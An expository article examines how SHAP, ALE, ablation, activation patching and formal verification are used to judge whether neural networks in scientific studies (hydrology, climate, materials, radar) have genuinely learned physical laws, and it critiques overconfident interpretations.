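A researcher can turn SHAP values into a curve by averaging them at each value of the feature. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) did this for neural networks, and *midr* (2025), a paper on splitting black-box models into simpler effects, defines a SHAP effect curve by the same average. In this example, the mean of x₂ is −x₁ at each value of x₁, so the average SHAP value is x₁ − x₁²/2 + 1/6, the same as the ALE curve.

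The bend in this curve comes from an interaction between correlated features, as in Grömping's example. Without the x₁x₂ term, or with independent features, both methods would give the straight line x₁. A scientist who saw the curve level off at high values of x₁ might mistake it for physical saturation, and might take the same shape from the second method as confirmation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, derived the ALE part of this result for normally distributed features. If x₂ changes by β on average for each unit of x₁, the ALE curve of the product x₁x₂ contains the term βx₁²/2, while the PD curve stays straight. In the example, β is −1. They also show that an M plot is, up to a constant, the sum of the ALE curve and the accumulated effects of the other features that change with x₁. Here those effects are −x₁ − x₁²/2, so the M plot is −x₁² plus a constant.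 ALE removes the separate effect of x₂ but keeps half of the M plot's bend.

The exact match between SHAP and ALE depends on the interaction being a simple product and on the average of x₂ being linear in x₁. Otherwise, the two curves can differ. But both methods still average over the values of x₂ that accompany each value of x₁, so neither provides an independent check on this kind of bend.

A SHAP dependence plot would show little sign of the interaction either. Interactions normally appear as vertical scatter, but here x₂ hardly varies among points with the same x₁. If the noise in x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.05, the scatter has a standard deviation of at most 0.025, on a curve that rises by 2. A PD plot would show the straight line, but only by evaluating the network far from the data. A second-order ALE plot would detect the interaction if the network has learned it accurately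 near the data.

In this example, the bent curves for x₁ and x₂ do very well on Selbæk and Hammer's test because their sum reproduces the predictions almost perfectly. The straight PD curves, x₁ and x₂, nearly cancel and reproduce almost nothing, although they show the correct average response to changing one feature alone. A set of curves can therefore do very well on the test even if each one is easy to misread.

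*Application of interpretable machine learning for cross-diagnostic inference* (2024), a study of measurements from the ST40 fusion device, found nearly identical average ALE and SHAP results for a neural network. For a random forest, the curves had roughly the same shape but differed by a constant. ALE and marginal SHAP must give the same curve in a model that only adds up separate effects, so the neural network's match may mean that its interactions were weak. The match is little evidence that the curves describe the physics of the device.

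### Choosing between the methods

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend using global methods to check broad trends and physical realism, and local ones to examine particular cases such as failures. The main differences are:

| | ALE | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How does a small change in this feature affect predictions, on average, near the data? | How much does each feature contribute to the difference between this prediction and the baseline? | How much does learning each feature's value change the expected prediction? |
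| Local or global | Global | Local, but researchers can average it | Local, but researchers can average it |
| Interactions | Averaged into the curve, with separate plots for pairs | Split among the features involved | Split among the features involved and those correlated with them |
| Need to extrapolate | Small, within each interval | Large when features are strongly correlated | Small if the estimated distributions are accurate |
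| Cost | Two predictions per data point for each feature | Often thousands of predictions for each case | As for marginal SHAP, plus estimating the distributions |
| Typical misreading | A bend is a response to this feature alone | A positive value means that raising the feature raises the prediction | A feature with credit is one the model uses |

A researcher who wants to know why a network predicted unusually high evaporation on one July day needs marginal SHAP, with a background sample that suits the question. If the features are strongly correlated, grouping them first is safer. Conditional SHAP is better for finding which measurements carry information about the prediction, for example when choosing which of several related variables to study next.

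ALE is the better starting point for checking whether predicted evaporation levels off on hot days. If the curve levels off, the researcher should look at second-order plots of temperature with humidity, sunlight and soil moisture before attributing the bend to temperature. Splitting the data by a correlated feature, as in Grömping's stratified plots, can also show whether the bend remains when that feature hardly varies.

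ALE's total-effect score for ranking features is less affected by extrapolation than marginal SHAP and takes much less computation. Reporting the main-effect score beside it shows whether a feature matters by itself or mostly through interactions, as the type of day does for bike rentals. Neither score shows how the ranking would change with another network, so the researcher still has to train several.

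## How scientific papers infer learned physics

When a network predicts held-out data well and its SHAP ranking or ALE curve agrees with textbook physics, researchers often conclude that the network has learned the physics. The strength of this evidence depends on what else could have produced the agreement and on what the researchers would have concluded from a different plot.

### What a match can rule out

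A plot that matches expectations rules out some serious faults, such as a network that relies on the date alone or a data set with two columns swapped. A rough idea of what a sensible plot looks like is enough to catch these faults.

A match between a SHAP or accumulated local effects plot and known physics supports the claim that a network has learned the physics only if the match is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, hypothetically, that networks that have learned how humidity limits evaporation show the expected downward curve 95% of the time, and that networks using humidity only as a stand-in for cloud show it 80% of the time. A scientist who considers these two explanations equally likely before seeing the curve should then raise the probability of learned physics from 50% to only 54% (0.95 divided by (0.95 + 0.80)). If networks using the stand-in showed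 the curve only 5% of the time, seeing it would raise the probability to 95%.

Coarse comparisons are usually closer to the 54% case, because many functions share a sign, a top-ranked feature or a rising curve. For example, the maximum vapour pressure of air rises roughly exponentially from 1.71 kPa at 15°C to 3.17 kPa at 25°C, but a straight line between those two points is never more than about 4% off. An ALE curve that shifts by 5% from one trained network to the next therefore cannot be used to distinguish the physical law from the straight line. A close match between ALE and SHAP, as in the ST40 fusion study, does not narrow down which physical relationships would fit the curves either.

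The choice of inputs also makes a match with theory likely. Researchers generally give a network variables that are relevant according to theory, so almost any top-ranked variable would have a textbook explanation. A harder test would include a few decoys, such as a variable correlated with the real causes but with no physical effect, and check that they rank low.

### Networks trained on known material laws

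In *Neural Networks as Physics-Consistent Surrogates*, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah (2025) conclude that their networks are not merely fitting curves but "learning the underlying physical mechanisms of stiffness, history-dependence, and temporal damping". This is one of the strongest claims of its kind. They used textbook formulas to calculate the stress (internal force per unit area) in three deformed materials: a rubber-like solid, a metal that can deform permanently, and a solid that slowly relaxes under load. They generated 10,000 noise-free sequences for each material and trained a separate network on each set. The networks for the metal and the relaxing solid explained more than 99% of the variance in stress.

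For the rubber-like solid, the network has a single input, the amount of stretch. The paper explains the network with Input × Gradient and with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope of the network's output between an unstretched baseline and the given stretch. Both sets of attributions followed the expected trend, and the paper says that their match with the material's stiffness proves that the network learned that stiffness.

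When a network has only one input, however, Integrated Gradients always equals the prediction minus the baseline prediction, because adding up a curve's slope gives back the curve. Its agreement with the stress curve therefore shows only that the network predicts stress well. Stiffness is the slope of the same curve, so a smooth model that fits the curve closely will normally get the stiffness right too. A table of stresses with smooth interpolation between entries would pass both tests.

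The metal is a better test, because its stress depends on its loading history. Some of its strain (relative deformation) disappears when the load is removed, and the rest, the plastic strain, remains. SHAP gave plastic strain 68% of the total importance and overall strain 32%. Pati and Mallikarjunaiah take this as evidence that the network has internalised a memory of past loading. But plastic strain was one of the inputs, and it already records the loading history. In the formula that generated the data,

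stress = E × (strain − plastic strain)

where E is the stiffness of the metal. Anyone who knows E and both strains can find the stress by subtraction, without remembering anything. The network apparently received the plastic strain from the previous time step, but with about 1,000 steps per loading cycle the difference is small.

In the same formula, equal changes in the two strains change the stress by equal amounts in opposite directions, so for a fixed E, marginal SHAP would divide the importance according to how much each strain varies in the data. A split of 68 to 32 would require plastic strain to vary about twice as much as overall strain. In simple back-and-forth loading, plastic strain varies less than overall strain because part of each cycle is elastic. The split may therefore conflict with the physics, although the paper presents it as a match.

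The paper's dependence plot has a similar problem. At the same strain, the SHAP values for strain vary with the plastic strain, which the paper attributes to the coupling between the two in the material law. But the formula only subtracts one from the other, and without an interaction, exact marginal SHAP values would show no such scatter. The scatter could come from the network's use of earlier time steps, from estimation error, or from how the network splits its reliance between two correlated inputs. Calculating the expected SHAP values from the formula first would have revealed the discrepancy.

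For the relaxing solid, Pati and Mallikarjunaiah examined the network's three internal layers instead of using SHAP. They associate the layers with fast, moderate and slow loss of memory, citing slopes of −11.93, −12.09 and −11.89 in a frequency analysis. By their rule, a more negative slope means a faster loss, so the middle layer should be the fastest. The three slopes also differ by less than 2%.

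### Gravity waves and the definition of the target

When wind blows over mountains, it can set off gravity waves, disturbances that carry momentum upwards and affect the winds where they break. Most climate models have grids too coarse to resolve all of these waves. Haslauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves*, trained networks to estimate the momentum the waves carry. The inputs were the winds and temperature at 37 heights and five descriptions of the terrain, 153 numbers in all. The training data were 24.5 million columns of air from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. On 36 days from another year, the networks explained between 56% and 72% of the variance, depending on the waves and regions covered.

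According to SHAP, the east–west momentum flux at a given height depended mainly on the terrain and on the east–west and vertical winds at that height, and less on the winds just below. This agrees with theory, in which waves travel mainly upwards and the background wind determines where they break. Haslauer and colleagues say that the analysis "suggests that the networks learned physically meaningful relationships".

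Part of this pattern would appear even if the network had learned nothing about how waves break. Haslauer and colleagues calculated the target at each height by multiplying the wave part of the horizontal wind by the vertical wind at the same height, then averaging over the grid cell. A network that had learned only to estimate this product would rely heavily on those two winds at that height. Winds at neighbouring heights tend to be similar, so some of the importance would spread to them.

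The importance of winds at higher levels is a more informative test, because waves that travel upwards should carry little information down. SHAP did assign importance to winds above the predicted height. Haslauer and colleagues relate this to vertical wind shear, the change in wind with height. For levels much further up, they suggest that the waves may have generated secondary waves, or that the network may be using relationships that are "correlated, but not causal". Stating the second possibility is good practice, but SHAP cannot show which explanation is correct.

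Two of the terrain features, ground steepness and variation in height, have a reported correlation of 0.98. SHAP ranked both highly, but at that correlation it is safer to interpret them together as a measure of rough terrain.

Another result in the paper does not depend on SHAP values. A network trained on small-scale waves over all land explained 58% of the variance over mountains but only 33% over flat ground. This difference would be expected if the network's skill came from mountain waves, and the result could easily have been different. The evidence is still indirect, because waves over flat ground come from storms and weather fronts that the inputs describe poorly.

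### When the explanation does not match

*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* shows how a result with the wrong sign can end up supporting the physics. The researchers trained a network with eight hidden layers on nearly 10 million samples from a climate simulation of the Gulf Stream region. From 244 inputs, the network predicts how much heat, moisture and momentum small-scale motions carry up or down. It explains 50% to 80% of the variance at the heights where these fluxes matter most. The researchers computed SHAP values using DeepExplainer with 2,000 background samples and 1,000 test samples, and repeated the calculation on ten random subsets. The repeats show how much the SHAP values depend on the choice of samples, but not how much they would change if the network were retrained.

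In the SHAP results, warm air at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere and cold air near the surface were associated with stronger upward moisture fluxes. The paper acknowledges that this is the opposite of the expected relationship, since warm air above cold air is stable and normally suppresses rising motion. It suggests that stability may be needed to suppress ordinary convection so that slantwise convection, in which air rises along a sloping path, can occur.

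This explanation may be correct, and it is worth testing whether the pattern occurs only in conditions that favour slantwise convection. But the SHAP result prompted the explanation, so it cannot also support it. If the sign had been reversed, the ordinary account of stability would have explained it. When either result would agree with the physics, a match is equally likely whether or not the network has learned the mechanism, so a match is not evidence that it has.

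The signs of SHAP values are also easy to misread. The researchers say that a value's sign can indicate how the output responds when a feature changes in a given direction, but it does not always do so. To summarise the values, they reversed the sign of each one whenever the feature was below its average, then averaged the results. The discussion of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem used two functions, f(x) = x and g(x), which equals 1 + 3x below zero and 1 − x above. This average is exactly 0.5 for both, even though g falls as x increases above zero.

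The study also compared SHAP with ablation experiments, and the two gave different results for which inputs were important. Adding vertical air velocity to a network that already had all the other inputs improved its performance by about 20%, and terms describing how winds spread apart or converge were also very useful. SHAP gave vertical velocity a fairly small share of the total importance and the wind terms almost none. The researchers attribute the first difference to a rare type of heavy rainfall, 0.3% of the samples, in which vertical velocity matters a great deal. They speculate that the network relied on inputs correlated with the wind terms instead of the terms themselves.

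SHAP and ablation can both be right, because they measure different things, but only the ablation results pointed strongly to a practical problem. The researchers had averaged the vertical velocity from a fine-scale simulation, and the strongest updrafts in the averaged data were more than twice as fast as those in a comparable coarse simulation. The input therefore probably gave the network information about small-scale motions that a coarse model would not contain.

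In its general statements, the paper warns that SHAP and ablation reveal correlations that need not be causal, and that interpretation is hardest where physicists have no strong prior understanding. The second problem makes it harder to use these methods to discover new physics.

Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, had a better standard for judging a mismatch between an explanation and the physics. Their network sorts points in the ocean into six types of circulation, using eight inputs such as depth, sea level and the twisting force of the wind. Earlier researchers had defined the types by grouping places where the terms of the governing equations balance in similar ways, which gave a rough table of the inputs that should matter for each type. The network is Bayesian, meaning each weight has a range of plausible values,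 so Clare and colleagues could sample many networks and see how much the explanations varied. Trained on the rest of the world's oceans, the network classified 80% of the Atlantic correctly.

They explained it with SHAP and with *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They planned to trust the explanations more if the two methods agreed with each other and with physical theory. They calculated SHAP exactly, partly because faster estimators assume independent features. Using all 256 coalitions avoids sampling error, but correlated features still cause problems.

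The LRP results differed from the table for two of the circulation types. In type A, where the network made most of its mistakes, LRP marked as unhelpful two inputs that should have been important. Clare and colleagues conclude that the network was weighting these inputs incorrectly. In type B, the network made almost no use of the slopes of the seabed and the sea surface, which should also have been important, but its predictions were accurate and confident. In this case, they see potential to learn about ocean processes from the network.

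So the network's accuracy determined whether a mismatch counted as an error or a possible discovery. Accuracy is a weak basis for that decision, because the wind and sea level together might identify a region well enough that the slopes add little to the prediction, whatever drives the currents there.

The word "unhelpful" is also a problem because a negative relevance means that an input lowered the score, which can be exactly what an accurate prediction needs. In the earlier model x₁ − x₂, where x₂ records the noise in x₁, x₂ can have a negative attribution even though the prediction would not be perfect without it. A negative value therefore does not show that the network has weighted an input incorrectly.

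### A stable ranking in a model that transfers badly

In *Data-Efficient Indentation Size Effect Mitigation in Steels Using Machine Learning*, Karamov and Karamov (2026) do not draw the usual conclusion that their models learned physics, even though they could compare their results with a well-understood effect. Engineers measure hardness by pressing a diamond tip into a material, and very shallow dents make steel appear harder than it is. Karamov and Karamov trained seven models, including four neural networks, on 703 dents in three steels to predict the hardness that a deeper dent would give. They write that their SHAP values and their analysis of the networks' internal activity "are not evidence of a physical mechanism".

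The results justify this caution. In the random forest, three features accounted for 87% of the total SHAP importance and ranked highest in all five training runs. All three have a clear physical meaning: the ratio of hardness to stiffness, a hardness measure that doesn't depend on the estimated contact area, and the share of work that went into permanent deformation. The forest was also among the most accurate models on held-out dents from the three training steels. By the usual argument, these results would mean that the forest had learned the physics.

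On a fourth steel, however, the forest had the largest average error of all seven models, at 10.2%. The smallest error, 3.7%, came from a simple linear regression, which had been the least accurate model on the held-out dents. One of the ordinary neural networks had an error of 4.3%, although its SHAP ranking varied more between training runs than the forest's. A stable and physically sensible ranking therefore didn't indicate whether a model would work on new material. Nor did accuracy on the held-out dents, because they came from the same steels and loads as the training data.

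Two of the networks had some physics built in. They predicted a correction q, rather than the hardness itself, and divided the measured hardness by √(1 + q), a form taken from an established theory of the effect. In one of them, the depth of the dent accounted for 28% of the SHAP importance for q, the largest share of any input, and shallower dents led to larger corrections, as the theory predicts. Removing depth as an input and retraining almost doubled the error on the fourth steel, from 4.8% to 9.3%. The SHAP ranking and the retraining experiment therefore both indicate that the network needs depth.

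Even this network did not apply the correction reliably to other materials. When Karamov and Karamov trained it on the two softer steels and tested it on the hardest, its average error was 36%, compared with 12% for linear regression. On fused silica, a glass that shows almost no size effect and so needs almost no correction, its average error was 31%. Leaving the measurements uncorrected would have given an error of about 2%. The network had learned that shallow dents need a larger correction in steels like those it was trained on, but it had not learned to recognize when a material needs no correction.

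### What researchers say about their own fields

Hydrologists have raised similar doubts. In *How much X is in XAI*, Maier, Taghikhah and colleagues review explainable AI in water research and find that hydrologists often treat its methods as radically new, although many closely resemble older ways of examining models. The University of Adelaide's summary of the review, *XAI benefits to hydrological modelling obscured by hype* (2024), describes the resulting insights as possibly less revolutionary than their proponents suggest. If the methods resemble older ones, hydrologists can judge them by standards they already have. Few would accept that a rainfall model is physically correct just because changing its inputs moves its output in the expected direction.

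In *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods* (2026), a post on the European Geosciences Union's website, the hydrologist Emma Ford describes using random forests and SHAP to study winter floods in British rivers that people have altered little. The most important features changed when she altered the model's set-up, added new predictors, changed the spatial scale or switched to another interpretation method. A researcher who tried only one combination would not have seen that the ranking of features depended on these choices.

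Latitude and longitude can improve a flood model because rainfall, soils and rivers vary across the country, but a coordinate does not cause a flood. Ford says that such predictors may help a model represent broad regional patterns without describing a direct physical control. If longitude topped a SHAP ranking, a reader would quickly see that it was not a physical cause. It is much harder to notice when a model uses a physically plausible variable, such as the dryness of the local climate, to identify the region in the same way.

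Ford and colleagues add the predictors in groups: location, weather patterns, river catchment characteristics, and rainfall. After each addition, they check how the model's accuracy and SHAP values change. If location loses its importance once the catchment features are in the model, it was probably standing in for them. The order still matters, because a group added late can contribute only what the earlier groups have not supplied. Ford regards feature importance as evidence about a model's behaviour in a particular set-up, not as a ranking of what causes floods.

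### How people read the plots

Scientists can also go wrong by misreading a correct explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use SHAP and another tool, which fits models made of readable curves. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 more. The participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. They build models for a living but were not looking for physical laws, so the study does not show how often scientists make the same mistakes.

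Similar errors appear in scientific papers. A positive SHAP value means that the feature raised the prediction relative to the baseline, whatever the sign of the input. Haslauer and colleagues, for example, write that this is true for positive inputs but that the reverse holds for negative ones. Their rule describes the slope of a line through zero. The error does not affect their published rankings, which use absolute SHAP values, but a reader who applied the rule to a westward wind, recorded as a negative number, would get the direction of its contribution backwards.

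## Direct tests of the physics a network has learned

Researchers can avoid many of these misreadings by writing down what the physics requires before they look at any results, then checking whether the model's predictions agree. For example, warmer air with the same rainfall should not raise a river's flow, at least where there is no snow to melt. A model can clearly fail that test, whereas people can think of a physical explanation for almost any SHAP ranking. Some of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while others alter the calculations inside the network.

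### Rivers that rise in warm, dry weather

Hydrologists often predict river flow with long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process a weather record step by step and retain information about earlier weather. In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) examined an LSTM that predicted flow well in 672 North American catchments (areas of land that drain into a river). Its inputs included precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited).

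Bayati and colleagues extracted the network's *impulse responses*, which are the changes in flow over the days after one input briefly rises while the others stay the same. The simplest way to measure one is to run a network twice, once on the recorded weather and once with a single day's temperature raised, and subtract the first flow curve from the second.

In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, short rises in temperature coincided with higher simulated flow, even without rainfall. The simulated water also moved through the catchment faster. Warm air should instead dry the soil and leave less water for the river. In snowy catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration as a driver of meltwater, probably because both are high on warm, sunny days.

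A SHAP ranking would have given little warning of this, because temperature and evaporative demand are major influences on river flow, so ranking them highly would have looked correct. An ALE curve for one day's temperature might have shown the wrong sign, but it would have averaged wet and dry days together and would not have shown how the response develops over the following days.

Changing temperature alone has a weakness too, because evaporative demand normally rises with it. Suppose a network adds 2 units of flow for a warm day and subtracts 3 for the higher demand. Its response to temperature alone has the wrong sign, but its combined response of −1 has the right sign. A fair test would also change the two inputs together.

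Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal confounding, missing inputs and training on very different kinds of catchment at once. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes extracting the same kind of response from the measured flow and from the model, which could narrow down these causes. If the measured flow also rises after warm, dry days, the network has learned a real pattern in the data, whatever its cause; otherwise, the network has introduced the pattern itself.

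### Thirty-seven tests of conservation

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns requirements of this kind into a benchmark of 37 tests for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. Many of the tests run a model twice on the same artificial weather, with one input changed. For instance, adding a storm on a given day must not change the flow on any earlier day. The software generates new weather for each run and hides the pass marks from the model, so developers cannot tune a model to a fixed test set.

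Li and colleagues checked the tests on 18 reference models with exact physics, which had to pass, and 59 deliberately broken models, which had to fail. They also fitted two simple models to the same artificial flow record, one that conserved water and one that lost 15% of its water input to an unreported sink. The conserving model explained 97% of the variance in flow and the leaking model 93%, so both rate as very good under a widely used guideline that sets the threshold at 75%. SHAP would not expose the leak either, because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the baseline whether or not the model conserves water.

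Li and colleagues then tested 32 models. Of the 28 that they could score on at least five tests, only three passed all their tests, and those three were exact references. An LSTM trained for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. But neural networks are not the only models that fail such tests. Conventional models, which contain explicit physical equations, passed 76% of their tests, compared with 74% for AI models. Nearly half of the model–test pairs had no score, because many models do not output quantities that the tests need, such as soil moisture or snow.

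### Searching every possible input

Running a model on selected inputs can reveal violations but cannot rule them out. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses a method that can prove there are none. Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of the ground towards a riverbank or similar drop, called a free face, when an earthquake liquefies the soil. Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, ground slope and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking in units of gravity (g). The main model, an ensemble of 100 boosted trees, classified 82.5% of held-out sites correctly.

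Kumar set four requirements:

- Where groundwater is more than 5 m deep, the model must not predict spreading.
- Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- More than 2.5 km from a free face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- The same must hold on nearly flat ground, which is a weaker version of the third requirement.

Each tree applies if-then rules to an input and outputs a number. The model adds these numbers and a constant, and predicts spreading if the total is positive. Kumar wrote the model as one logical formula and passed it to a *solver*, a program that determines whether any input satisfies a set of conditions. For the first requirement, the conditions were groundwater deeper than 5 m and a positive total. The solver either finds such an input, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists in the range under study.

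In Kumar's two-tree illustration, the first tree gives −0.1 or 0.05 when groundwater is deep, depending on the shaking. The second gives 0.2 within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 farther away. The solver can combine 0.05 and 0.2 for a positive total, so the requirement fails.

The full model broke all four requirements. At one counterexample, groundwater was 5.65 m deep, but the model gave a 91% probability of spreading. On the model's log-odds scale, the SHAP values were +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking, +0.52 for slope and −0.12 for groundwater, so the feature that broke the requirement had the smallest value in magnitude. An engineer would see a site near a free face with strong shaking and a steep slope, and probably accept the prediction.

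SHAP described the model correctly here. The error was in the model, which gave deep groundwater a small share when it should have outweighed the other three features. An engineer who had this requirement in mind could have spotted the problem in the same plot, but one who only checked whether the top features were plausible would have missed it.

A SHAP dependence plot revealed the violation of the second requirement, since the SHAP values for shaking dropped sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g. An ALE curve can look right even when a model breaks a requirement. Kumar retrained the trees so that predicted risk could never rise with groundwater depth, so the ALE curve for depth could never rise either. The new model still predicted spreading at a site 11 m from a free face, where the groundwater was 5.014 m deep.

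The solver also found a violation of the third requirement in 0.19 seconds, after a grid search of 1.6 billion inputs had found none. The violation covers only a 5 m range of distances, on almost flat ground, so it matters more for a safety guarantee than for the physics. Kumar notes that the thresholds of 5 m, 2.5 km and 0.35 g are specific to Christchurch and not physical laws.

These results concern tree ensembles, and only part of the method carries over to neural networks. A tree ensemble divides the inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives one prediction in each, so a solver can analyze it exactly. Networks whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum also divide the inputs into finitely many regions, but a hundred such neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. Kumar notes that verifying neural networks is possible but takes more computation.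 For a large network, researchers may be able to search for counterexamples but not prove that there are none. The lesson about SHAP applies fully to neural networks, because any model can give a dangerous prediction in which the neglected feature has a small attribution.

### The Doppler law inside a radar network

A radar measures how fast something approaches or recedes from the *Doppler shift*, a change in the frequency of the reflected wave:

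f = 2v / λ

where v is the speed along the line of sight and λ is the radar's wavelength. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?*, studied networks that predict a radar signal from the positions of 53 markers on a walking person. The training data contained neither v nor f, so a network could follow the law only by working out speed from changes in position.

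They measured how closely the average frequency in each network's output tracked the frequency expected from the markers' motion. They also rescaled the motion along the line of sight by various factors and checked whether the predicted frequency changed in proportion. A perfect scaling score is 1, and a network whose response never changed would score about 0. The results below are averages over six training runs:

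| Network | Prediction error (dB) | Correlation with expected frequency | Scaling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 4.76 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| Without attention between markers | 4.73 | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| Without attention between moments in time | 4.95 | 0.302 | −1.116 |
| Simple network with one hidden layer | 8.03 | 0.010 | 0.654 |

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. Without attention over time, the error rose by only about 4%, but the network no longer followed the Doppler law. The last row shows that the scaling score is not enough by itself. The simple network scored fairly well because the score compares a network's response with its own earlier output, even if that output was wrong.

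In *LAWFUL* (2026), the same three researchers looked for the parts of the original transformer that produce this behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Calculate each marker's speed along the line of sight from its recorded positions.
2. Create altered recordings in which this part of the motion is multiplied by a factor α, while sideways motion stays the same.
3. Run the network on the original and altered recordings, and reduce each predicted signal to its average frequency.
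4. Compare the change in frequency with the law, which requires it to scale by α.
5. Run the original recording again, but replace the outputs of selected components with those saved from the altered run. This is called *activation patching*. If the prediction changes as it did for the altered recording, those components are enough to carry the response.

The whole network scored 0.988 for values of α between −1.16 and 1.16. Patching nine of its 18 components recovered 91% of that score, and seven of the nine were in the part of the network that handles time. Patching the other nine instead produced a response that did not follow the law. The network's response was also small for sideways motion alone, which should produce almost no Doppler shift.

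The researchers also tested whether a simple linear formula could read speed from the network's internal activity. The formula explained about 2% of the variance in speed when applied before the attention over time, and 76% when applied to the combined output of the attention units in the nine components. Patching showed that the scaling response depended mainly on which moments the network compared, so the researchers think the network estimates speed by comparing positions at suitable time gaps.

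SHAP could not have shown this. Each input gives the three coordinates of 53 markers at 256 moments, or 40,704 numbers, none of which is a speed. SHAP would divide the prediction among these positions without showing whether the network had computed speed from them.

Even a network that underestimated every change by 11% would score 0.988, because the formula squares the errors. In the earlier tests, when the motion was reversed, networks of the same design predicted the right direction of the frequency shift only about 70% of the time. Some of those errors may have occurred when the shift was close to zero, where they hardly affect the scaling score.

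The range of α extends only 16% beyond the fastest overall body motion in the training data, and the network stopped following the law closely outside that range. All the recordings came from one person. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one linear law in one kind of transformer, and that larger networks or nonlinear laws may need different procedures.

### Hidden features of physics-informed networks

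A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes a position and a time and predicts a quantity such as temperature. Its training penalises any violation of a known differential equation, so researchers supply the physics from the start. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) examined whether the hidden layers of such networks contain recognisable physical quantities. They trained three networks for each of six equations, including those for heat flow and a travelling wave.

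Patil and colleagues recorded the 128 values in each network's last hidden layer at 20,000 points in space and time. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites those values as a combination of 512 patterns called atoms, with only some active at each point. For each physical quantity, such as the temperature gradient, they picked the atom whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They calculated the quantities from separate solutions of the equations, because the network's own output would be related to its last layer by construction. Finally, they subtracted each chosen atom's contribution from the hidden layer and mapped where the output changed.

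The best correlations averaged between 0.68 and 0.94 across the six equations. For heat flow, 80% of the effect of removing an atom fell within 17% of the domain. When the researchers instead removed components found by principal component analysis, a standard way of breaking down data, the same share of the effect covered 70% of the domain. Patil and colleagues report that removing atoms affected the output where those atoms were active, which they regard as evidence of a mechanism.

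However, that match follows from the algebra. The last layer feeds into the output through a weighted sum, so removing an atom changes the output by the atom's activity multiplied by a constant. Whatever the atom represents, removing it has three times the effect where it is three times as active. The intervention can show how strongly an atom affects the output, but the map of its effect adds nothing to the map of its activity.

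The comparison with randomly chosen atoms is also doubtful. By the paper's formula, a positive score means that the random atoms had more concentrated effects than the selected ones, yet the paper presents positive scores as a success. The average score is positive for four of the six equations. A simpler linear method also gave more concentrated effects than the autoencoder for three equations.

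The strongest correlation came from a network that failed to predict a wave moving at speed 30, with an error of 95%. One of its atoms had a correlation of 0.95 with x − 30t, the quantity that stays constant as the wave travels. Patil and colleagues conclude that the network had learned this property of the equation despite its poor predictions. But if x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, x − 30t has a correlation of −0.998 with time alone. An atom that varied only with time, one of the network's two inputs, could have produced the same result.

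The atoms are not unique either. When Patil and colleagues retrained the autoencoder on the same PINN, only 1% to 2% of the atoms had a close counterpart in the new set. The tests cover small networks and problems in one spatial dimension.

### Linking physical quantities to layers

Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, test what a physics-informed neural network (PINN) has learned by changing its weights. The researcher first draws the physics as a graph, with arrows from each quantity to those it affects. The tool then increases the weights by a small random percentage, one layer at a time, runs the network, and records how much each quantity changes. It links each quantity to the layer with the largest effect on it and, where the physics predicts a direction, checks whether the quantity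 changed in that direction. Repeating this for other time periods shows whether the links persist.

The main example is a PINN for Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a viscous fluid. The network's error was 3.9% over its training period, from time 0 to 1. The tool linked viscosity to the same layer in 69 of 100 trials, but the response usually had the wrong sign. Only two of seven quantities stayed linked to the same layer between times 0.5 and 0.8, even though this was within the training period. Only one did between times 1 and 2, where the error reached 32%.

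The wrong sign shows that a layer can have a large effect on a quantity without representing it correctly, but it does not show that the network has learned the wrong physics. The researchers trained the network for one fixed viscosity, so training did not require any part of it to represent viscosity as a variable. Increasing a layer's weights may also make the predicted flow change more abruptly, as it would at a lower viscosity.

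The shifts between layers are also uncertain. In the training period, the top layer for each of the other six quantities came first in only 23 to 35 of the 100 trials, so small changes could have put a different layer first. Patkhedkar and colleagues studied two simple systems and trained one network for each. They do not claim that the network encodes a quantity in only one layer.

### What a passed test leaves open

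Their second system was a damped oscillator. The network predicted its motion with an error of 1.1% over the training period, but soon afterwards the prediction stopped oscillating and settled far from the true resting point. Any test confined to the training period would have found close agreement with the law of motion, although the network had learned only that part of the curve.

Patching and similar methods can show that a network calculates an intermediate quantity such as speed, which is stronger evidence that it has learned the physics than correct outputs are. But researchers still have to show that the calculation works under new conditions. Good forecasts alone don't show that a network has learned the physics. Korving (2026), in *High Skill, Shallow Learning*, argues that LSTMs can forecast rivers well even when they cannot learn how water travels downstream because the discharge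 records hide it.

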